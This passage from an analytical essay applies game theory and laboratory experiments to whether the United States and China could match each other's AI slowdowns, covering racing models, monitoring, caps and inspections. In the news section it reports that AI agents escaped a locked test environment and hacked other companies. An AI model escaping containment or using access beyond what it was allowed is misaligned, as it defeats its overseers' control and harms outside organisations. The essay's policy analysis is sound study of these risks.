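Some environmental agreements have borrowed this design. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that stay out, and its 2016 Kigali Amendment limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* applies the same statistical method to Kigali as to Kyoto and Paris, and finds that participants sharply reduced their emissions of these gases. Exclusion may not fully explain the reductions,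 because replacing a refrigerant is much easier than replacing fossil fuels, and Kigali's own ban on trade with outsiders doesn't begin until 2033.

Trade agreements never fully excluded free riders either. GATT members generally had to offer each tariff cut to all other members, so a country could benefit from a deal between two others without giving anything in return. Negotiators limited this by bargaining over each product with its main supplier, which stood to gain most from the cut.

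The threat to retaliate also depends on the relative size of the two markets. When the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners in 2025, China retaliated heavily, but most of the others did not, because they had more to lose from a trade war than the United States did.

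## Is AI restraint a public goods problem?

States that restrain their AI development can't exclude a state that cheats from the resulting lower risk of catastrophe, though they could exclude it from their markets. To that extent, AI restraint is a public good, and each state has a reason to leave it to the others.

But restraint also affects which state leads. A state that races while its rival holds back may gain military or economic power over that rival. This part of its gain is the rival's loss, so the two states compete for it rather than share it.

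A lead may also be irreversible. If the first state to build a decisive system can stop others from catching up, cheating once is like cheating in the last round of a repeated game, when nobody can retaliate.

### One choice, several games

Suppose two states each decide whether to hold back or race. A state that races alone gains a lead worth 10, and its rival loses 10. Racing also creates a risk of catastrophe, and the expected loss from it is the same for both states. This loss is 50% larger if both race than if only one does. If both hold back, each gets 0.

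| Shared loss if one races | Shared loss if both race | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff from holding back alone | Payoff to each if both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | Contest |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | −14 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12 | 18 | −2 | −22 | −18 | Assurance |
| 24 | 36 | −14 | −34 | −36 | Holding back is dominant |

In the first row only the lead matters, so the states gain nothing by holding back together. The second row is a prisoner's dilemma, like Bob and Sally's radio station. Racing is each state's dominant strategy, but both would be better off if neither raced.

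The third row is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. This is the case Carlsmith has in mind when he disputes that restraint is like a public good. Each state will hold back without a subsidy or a penalty if it is confident that the other will too.

The game is an assurance game because the first racer creates most of the danger. A state that joins a race already under way adds only 6 to the shared loss and avoids losing 10. If the second racer added much more danger than the first, the game could instead be chicken, in which each state wants to race only if the other holds back. For example, if the shared loss were 4 with one racer and 18 with two, a state racing alone would gain 6, but a state whose rival was racing would lose 14 by holding back and 18 by joining in.

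Two governments may also disagree about which game they are playing. If one estimates the shared loss at 4 and the other at 12, the first will race no matter what the second does, and the second will race in response.

### Racing and pacing

An early formal model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, and competition pushes them to give up more. Knowing more about each other's progress can make disaster more likely. Because they choose only once, no developer can slow down in response to a rival's restraint.

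Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously. The model has four main parts:

- Each firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses, from zero to a maximum.
- A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate below that maximum.
- When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk stays the same or rises as the distance grows.
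- A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but both firms gain if they advance equally.

"Racing" means always developing at full speed. "Pacing" means that two firms keep to the threshold when they are level. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may pause to let it do so.

Suppose the maximum speed is one unit of capability a year and the threshold rises by half a unit. Each unit raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. The risk is the same at any distance above the threshold.

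Racing then adds half a unit a year more than pacing. If both firms race, each one's profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster than if both pace, which is half the difference between 20 and 10. Both firms would therefore rather pace together if the risk of disaster is above 5% a year. But a firm whose rival always races bears the harm from the rival's progress whether or not it slows down. By slowing down, it would give up half of 20, or 10 points of growth, so it slows down only if the risk is above 10% a year.

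| Risk of disaster above the threshold | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold rose by 0.8 units a year, the cutoffs would be 2% and 4%. Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If they are already far above the threshold, safety would take so long to catch up that they may keep racing.

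The players in this model are profit-maximizing firms, though Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. States may care more about their relative position than firms do. If the rival lost 18% instead of 10% from each unit of capability, the lower cutoff would fall from 5% to 1%, and the upper one would stay at 10%. Such rivals would gain little by racing together, so they could sustain pacing at lower risks, but each would still race if the other did.

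However, the model leaves out the possibility of an irreversible lead. A firm that falls behind can always develop at full speed, and no lead ends the competition. This makes pacing easier to sustain in the model than it might be between states that fear permanent defeat.

### Hidden progress and trust

Pacing depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which firms reveal a new capability only when they deploy it, after a fixed delay. A firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing fails at low risk and survives at high risk, whatever the delay. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the delay is short enough.

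In the example above, suppose the risk is 6% a year and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Pacing is then an equilibrium only if the delay is about two years or less. At a risk of 7% the limit is nearly five years, because the race that follows discovery is worse for the firms. The calculation assumes that a hidden system creates no danger until its developer deploys it, which may be too optimistic.

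In another model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can stop but can't restart, and each thinks the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms will very probably stop.

Faster monitoring can backfire at intermediate levels of trust. When a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring solves the problem, because a firm that stops first knows that its rival will follow almost at once.

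### Agreements with a clock

A fixed delay may be too simple for a long pause between states. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower, initially six months behind, that agree to stop advancing their AI capabilities for 36 months.

In Gan's example, each country values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4. They share control equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A country loses 0.8 by advancing and 0.2 by pausing. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

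| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1 each |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret advance in time can restart its own program, which leaves both with 1. If it doesn't find out in time, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%. At that level, a country that weighs the odds this way is deterred, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

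The time available to discover a secret program shrinks as the pause goes on. Capabilities stay frozen, but computing power keeps growing, so a secret program that starts later makes faster progress. A follower that starts at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader. If it starts after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. To keep the same chance of timely discovery, the countries have to monitor each other more intensively as the pause continues.

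Before monitoring costs, each country gains 1.5 from a pause, so it won't pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. In the main example, the cost of monitoring reaches this limit after 18.9 months, just over halfway through the planned pause.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't hold at all |
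| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't hold at all |

The dates depend on Gan's illustrative numbers. Gan also assumes that a follower wins the prize as soon as it passes the frozen leader. In the underlying simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still finish first, because the follower slows once it has nobody ahead to learn from. The shrinking window therefore matters most if even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a state can use it militarily.

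More danger can also weaken the agreement. In the simulation behind the example, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start. At that risk, the leader does better by staying paused even after it catches the follower cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible and the game becomes chicken. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, higher risk always favours pacing.

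### Does a worse catastrophe deter racing?

Models of an AI moratorium and models of preemption, in which each side tries to act before the other, differ on whether AI restraint is a public goods problem. Roussel and colleagues model two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how harmful losing control would be, how large the winner's advantage is, how far one state leads, and how certain both are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

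If the harm from losing control is small enough, both states race, especially when they are nearly level. If it is very large, both pause. In between, the states may face an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the laggard, seeing a chance to overtake, races. A smaller prize makes a joint pause easier to sustain. More uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible can also help, because neither state can be sure that racing would succeed.

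*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies a race that has already begun and reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Each side decides when to deploy, knowing that the other may deploy first. If a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally no matter who deployed, its size doesn't affect the comparison between deploying first and deploying second.

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) restates Tan's payoffs in short formulas that make this easy to check. Suppose a working system is worth 100, with 90 going to the first to deploy and 10 to the second. Deploying first costs 20, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe.

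| Loss to each side from catastrophe | Payoff from going first | Payoff from going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | −1 | 52 |
| 1,000 | −39 | −91 | 52 |

In the second row, both sides expect to lose, but each still prefers to go first. Tan calls the conditions that produce this the "suicide region" and shows that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. One remedy is to give the second side about 39% of the system's value, which would remove the advantage of going first. Another is to make a developer liable for unsafe deployment, since only that side would bear the cost.

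Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose whether to cooperate before a race begins. Mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first, as in the third row of the opening table.

The models differ on what happens if a state doesn't deploy first. Tan assumes that the state's rival will, so waiting doesn't avoid the danger. In the moratorium models, both sides can refrain. A worse catastrophe therefore deters a state only if it believes its own restraint can keep the other side from deploying, and that belief depends on monitoring and trust.

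### How much of the race is a contest?

A companion model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much of the extra risk from racing comes from each source. In the model, three AI laboratories compete for a commercial prize while their research adds to a danger they all share. They take 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff.

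Racing labs go faster because each wants the prize and each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Only the second cause is a public goods problem. Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk to the contest for the prize if racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% risk. Each share is the average of two calculations, because the result depends on which cause Gan removes first.

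The split is only illustrative, since Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce the assumed speed of the race. The split is also for companies, and the prize for states could be larger. But it shows why matching restraint may not be enough if the parties still expect a large reward for winning.

### People in a laboratory AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when speed brings both a prize and a risk. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Players also earned points each round.

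| Own choice | Points if the rival is safe | Points if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

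The experiment therefore had a prize but no shared danger, the reverse of the threshold experiments on dangerous climate change. The next table shows the average points a player could expect from the simplest strategies.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Always safe against an unsafe rival | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
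| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, the players did slightly better if both were always unsafe, so there was little reason to want restraint. At the higher risks they did much better if both stayed safe, but mutual safety was hard to sustain. In a nine-round race against a rival who was always safe, a player would win the whole prize by being unsafe in just one round. Even at the highest risk setting, that round carried only a 10% risk and raised the player's expected score from 59 points to 99. A rival who copied the player's previous move would draw level in the next round, unless the race ended first.

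People often chose unsafe development at every level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people chose it less often at 90% risk than at 60%, and found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis, so they need replication. The strongest predictor of a player's move was the rival's previous move. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen safe development, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next. This resembles conditional cooperation in public goods games.

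The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players who had just chosen safe development against a safe rival, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

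### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game with seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
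| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but similar averages can come from different behaviour. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into 11 common patterns. Humans produced all 11, while nearly all the sequences from the two Claude models fell into two patterns, both starting with mutual safe play.

The models also responded to different things. The rival's previous move best predicted the choices of both humans and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on who was ahead, and those of two Gemini models depended more on the level of risk.

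Some of this may reflect confusion, as it may in human experiments. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to another, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers swapped the code letters for safe and unsafe, even though the game was otherwise the same. Pham and colleagues didn't report the full test for the seven models in the table, so it is unclear how well those models understood the race.

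Researchers who use language models to simulate a race between states could therefore find mostly restraint or mostly racing, depending on which model they choose.

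## What does this predict for states matching each other's AI restraint?

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had agreed to slow its AI development. Calls for restraint came mainly from the companies building the most advanced systems. The American government replied that it had to stay ahead of China, while China objected to anything that might stop it catching up.

### The record in 2026

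On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, and wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

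A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an AI slowdown in an essay on 12 September and wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

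The Trump administration also rejected calls to slow down, citing the race with China, according to Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks with China, said on 8 September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

At a summit in Washington on 24 September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November, Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue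 involved no commitment to slow down.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. None of these accounts mentions a limit on AI development. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

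The talks have therefore not tested matching. The predictions below also depend on both governments preferring a joint slowdown to a race. A government that sees AI purely as a contest has no reason to accept any of these arrangements.

### If one state slows down alone

A state that slows down alone should expect little in return. In the two-party example, a party gives less when the other gives more. In the Nottingham experiment on moving first, second movers did little to reward partners who had given a lot. A rival state has another reason to keep developing AI, because the pause gives it a chance to catch up.

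The main exception is when a leader knows more than its followers. In the experiment by Potters and colleagues, leading by example raised contributions only when the leader alone knew what the good was worth. American companies have the most advanced models, so they may know more about the danger. If they gave up months of progress, Beijing might conclude that the danger was real.

An essay is much weaker evidence, because its author gives up little by writing it. Amodei's essay also recommended restrictions that would hold China back, so Beijing could explain the warning as a way to justify them.

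Participants in these experiments could not gain a lasting lead over each other, as rival states might, so states are probably even less likely to match each other's restraint. This prediction would look wrong if the leading American companies paused for several months and Chinese companies then slowed down without a deal. But Chinese companies might also slow down because they lacked chips or had fewer new American models to learn from. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the output of American models, which China denies (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

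### If each state makes its own pledge

When each government sets its own limit, it will probably promise little more than it already intended to do. In the Munich experiment, groups with unequal members invested much less under individual commitments than under a uniform commitment, and people broke many of their promises when nobody enforced them.

AI pledges would also be harder to compare than the tokens in Munich. If one government promised to test models before release and the other promised to license developers, each could claim to have done more.

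Domestic events could still lead a state to pledge a real sacrifice, just as Finland, Norway and Sweden taxed carbon before any global climate treaty existed. An accident seems the most likely cause. Altman said the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. The prediction would be wrong if a government cancelled a planned training run or delayed a finished model without a domestic shock and without asking its rival for anything.

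### If one state offers to match the other

With a matching rate, a state could promise to leave some of its computing power idle for each unit its rival leaves idle. But equal cuts can have very unequal effects, for example if the United States hypothetically had 100 units of computing power for AI and China had 20.

| Rule | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 |
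| Each gives up 10 units | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
| Each gives up 10% | 90 | 18 | 5 to 1 |
| Neither may exceed 50 units | 50 | 20, with room to grow to 50 | 2.5 to 1, then none |
| Neither may exceed 15 units | 15 | 15 | None |

A matching rate of 1 would nearly double the American advantage. To keep the ratio unchanged, the United States would have to give up five units for each one China gave up, and China would presumably ask for more.

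Governments seem unlikely to offer so much. In the Bristol experiment, students offered much smaller subsidies than theory predicted. But they had little to gain from a better offer. Governments would have far more at stake and could employ experts to work out the right rate, so the experiment is a fairly weak guide to how much they would offer. An opening offer that at least preserved the ratio, followed by real cuts on both sides, would count against this prediction.

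### If a pledge depends on the other side

A conditional pledge addresses the pressure the July signatories described, because nobody has to slow down alone. In the Heidelberg experiment, far more people contributed when they could attach conditions. With two leading states, each needs only the other's signature, which makes agreement easier than in a large group.

This is therefore the most promising way to take a first step, but such pledges can be fragile. In the same experiment, when some people might get nothing from the good, a few withdrawals near the end cancelled other people's contributions too. An AI agreement could collapse in the same way if a new government came to power or one side thought it was about to win.

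If a company in a third country could continue where their own companies had stopped, the two states might also need to make their pledges depend on that country. Each added condition makes the agreement safer for its members but gives another government the power to block it.

A serious conditional offer would be informative even if it failed. If a state refused a verifiable offer whose terms it accepted as fair, it would probably be because it saw AI as a contest or thought racing was worth the risk even if its rival held back. The prediction would then be wrong for that pair of states. A refusal over the terms would be much less informative.

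### What could a common cap limit?

A common cap would apply the same limit to both states. The laboratory evidence for such a commitment is strongest when the parties want similar levels, as participants did in the Munich experiment. The United States and China may disagree about both what to measure and what level to set.

| What the cap limits | How inspectors could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
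| Computing power used to train a model | Chip records, electricity use and visits to data centres | Better methods get more from the same computing power |
| Pace of release | Public announcements | Companies can keep advancing in private |
| Minimum share of computing power spent on safety | Company records | Some safety work also makes models more capable |

A limit on releases would be the easiest to check, but it would miss some of the danger. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the models that broke out of their companies' test environments in 2026 had not been released.

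A minimum share for safety would treat large and small developers alike. It would also require each state to contribute something, and people in the Nottingham experiment on the two frames matched contributions more readily than restraint. But it might not slow anyone down. A company that has 100 units of computing power and uses 20% of it for safety has 80 units left for other work, and 160 if its computing power doubles.

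Training compute is probably the best of the three to cap in a first agreement, because inspectors can count chips. States would need to revise the cap as training methods improved, and each revision would reopen the argument over who gained from the cap.

The side that is behind would accept an equal cap more readily if the cap left it room to grow. In the computing example, a limit of 50 units would suit China, which could grow from 20 to 50 while the United States halved its use. The United States would object, since Bessent considers its lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. American chip restrictions could also prevent China from ever reaching the limit, and Beijing would then regard the cap as unequal in practice.

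A freeze at current levels, by contrast, would suit the United States but keep China in second place. Lim and Kok note that Beijing has objected to measures that could limit its ability to catch up.

The two sides will probably deadlock or agree on a common rule that requires little of either, like the one on military decisions. A payment might help, as it did in the example of the unequal parties A and B. The United States could offer China access to better chips or a share of the benefits from advanced AI, though offering the chips would reverse its current policy. This prediction would be wrong if both governments accepted a cap that forced each to abandon existing plans, without any payment, threat or major accident.

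### When each side sees only part of the other's restraint

Restraint is hard to observe because it consists of things that did not happen. A rival can see that a company has delayed a release, but it may not know about a training run the company cancelled.

Suppose states A and B each fully match the restraint they see, but see only 80% of the other's. A holds back by 10 units. B sees 8 and matches that. A then sees 6.4 and matches that, so B sees and matches only 5.1. Their restraint has fallen by almost half, though neither has cheated or tried to do less than the other.

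| How each side responds | After 1 reply | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees 80% and matches all of it | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Sees 95% and matches all of it | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| Sees 80% and matches four-fifths of it | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Sees 80%, matches it and adds 1 unit | 9.0 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Sees 80%, matches it and adds 2 units | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

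Better verification slows the decline but doesn't stop it unless the inspectors see everything. Forgiveness can stop it. If each side holds back by one unit more than it sees the other hold back, restraint settles at 5 units, and if each adds two units, it stays at 10. But a side that adds two units holds back by that much even if its rival doesn't hold back.

If both sides know that they see exactly 80% of each other's restraint, each can correct for the missing part. In practice they would be unsure of the figure, and a rival could exaggerate how much of its restraint was invisible.

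A strict conditional pledge would do worse than gradual matching here. If A promised 10 units on condition that B also gave 10, a reading of 8 would cancel the deal even though B had kept its word. The parties could instead agree to count any reading of at least 7.5 as compliance, which would let both keep to 10 units. Either could then cut its actual restraint to about 9.4 without penalty, but that loss is small compared with the collapse of the agreement.

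This illustration involves a steady undercount, whereas Ambrus and Greiner's records contained random errors. Real monitoring would probably have both problems. The incident channel could help a government explain an accident before its rival treats it as cheating. However, Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify. Lim and Kok also note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

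States may not adjust as mechanically as they do in the example. If two rivals kept up the same level of restraint for years while their inspectors clearly missed much of it, undercounting would matter less than it does in the example.

### How to bring both sides in

Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade in order to get a mutual agreement.

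In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, a state that raced while its rival held back gained 6, so a trade penalty worth more than 6 would remove China's temptation to cheat. The United States would still have the same temptation, so the deal would be stable only if China could impose a similar penalty on the United States.

Trade threats could hurt China but might not produce an agreement. In Nordhaus's climate simulations, tariffs sustained moderate commitments much better than ambitious ones. China retaliated heavily against American tariffs in 2025, and the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). A new threat might also convince Beijing that the real purpose of a slowdown was to contain China. The proposal would gain support if China refused limits binding both countries,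 then accepted the same limits soon after a credible threat.

Choussat and Khoja concentrate on verification in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026). They propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could visit data centres, question employees and read internal messages, code and computing records, but could not change anything. This would let them check more detailed limits than a cap on computing power, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

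Critics of such agreements argue that states would refuse inspections that exposed trade secrets, and that a determined government could fake its computing records. Choussat and Khoja reply that many of these secrets already get out through spies and departing employees. They also argue that a large project would be hard to hide because few firms make advanced chips, and inspectors could compare those firms' sales with the computing power each country declares. As a precedent, they cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases.

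The inspections would matter most for conditional pledges and gradual matching, because both depend on what each side can see. The argument about secrets is less convincing. A government that already accuses its rival of stealing from AI companies may prefer to tighten security than to invite the rival's inspectors in. Counting warheads also revealed much less about how to build them than reading a company's code would reveal about its models. This objection would be much weaker if each country admitted inspectors to even one company.

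The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes smaller steps, including sharing AI research and creating a way to define urgent safety concerns. These steps would not slow development by themselves, but shared evidence could bring the two governments' views of the danger closer together, which might make a later agreement possible.

### The case against any slowdown

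Opponents of a slowdown argue that falling behind is the greater danger. Bessent says American companies need to keep their lead because attackers are already using Chinese models in cyberattacks. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A slowdown would also delay whatever benefits AI brings.

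This argument is strong if the main danger is a hostile state with better AI. In that case, slowing down without reliable monitoring could be a serious mistake, and a worse one if the technology is more powerful. The argument is weaker if the main danger is losing control of AI systems, including one's own. The agents that hacked other companies in July belonged to an American developer, and America's lead did not prevent the breach.

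Distrust of China is a good reason not to slow down alone, but a conditional pledge would take effect only after inspectors had confirmed that China was slowing down too. A joint freeze would also preserve the American lead. To refuse a joint freeze, a government would have to believe that the inspections would fail, that it could safely extend its lead, or that the benefits of faster progress outweighed the risk.

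China's leaders could oppose a freeze for a different reason, since it would keep China behind the United States. They might accept a slowdown that let China catch up, but the American government most wants to avoid that outcome. A limited trial with inspectors could address the distrust on both sides. If the inspectors found a large hidden project, opponents of a slowdown would have much better evidence than they do now.
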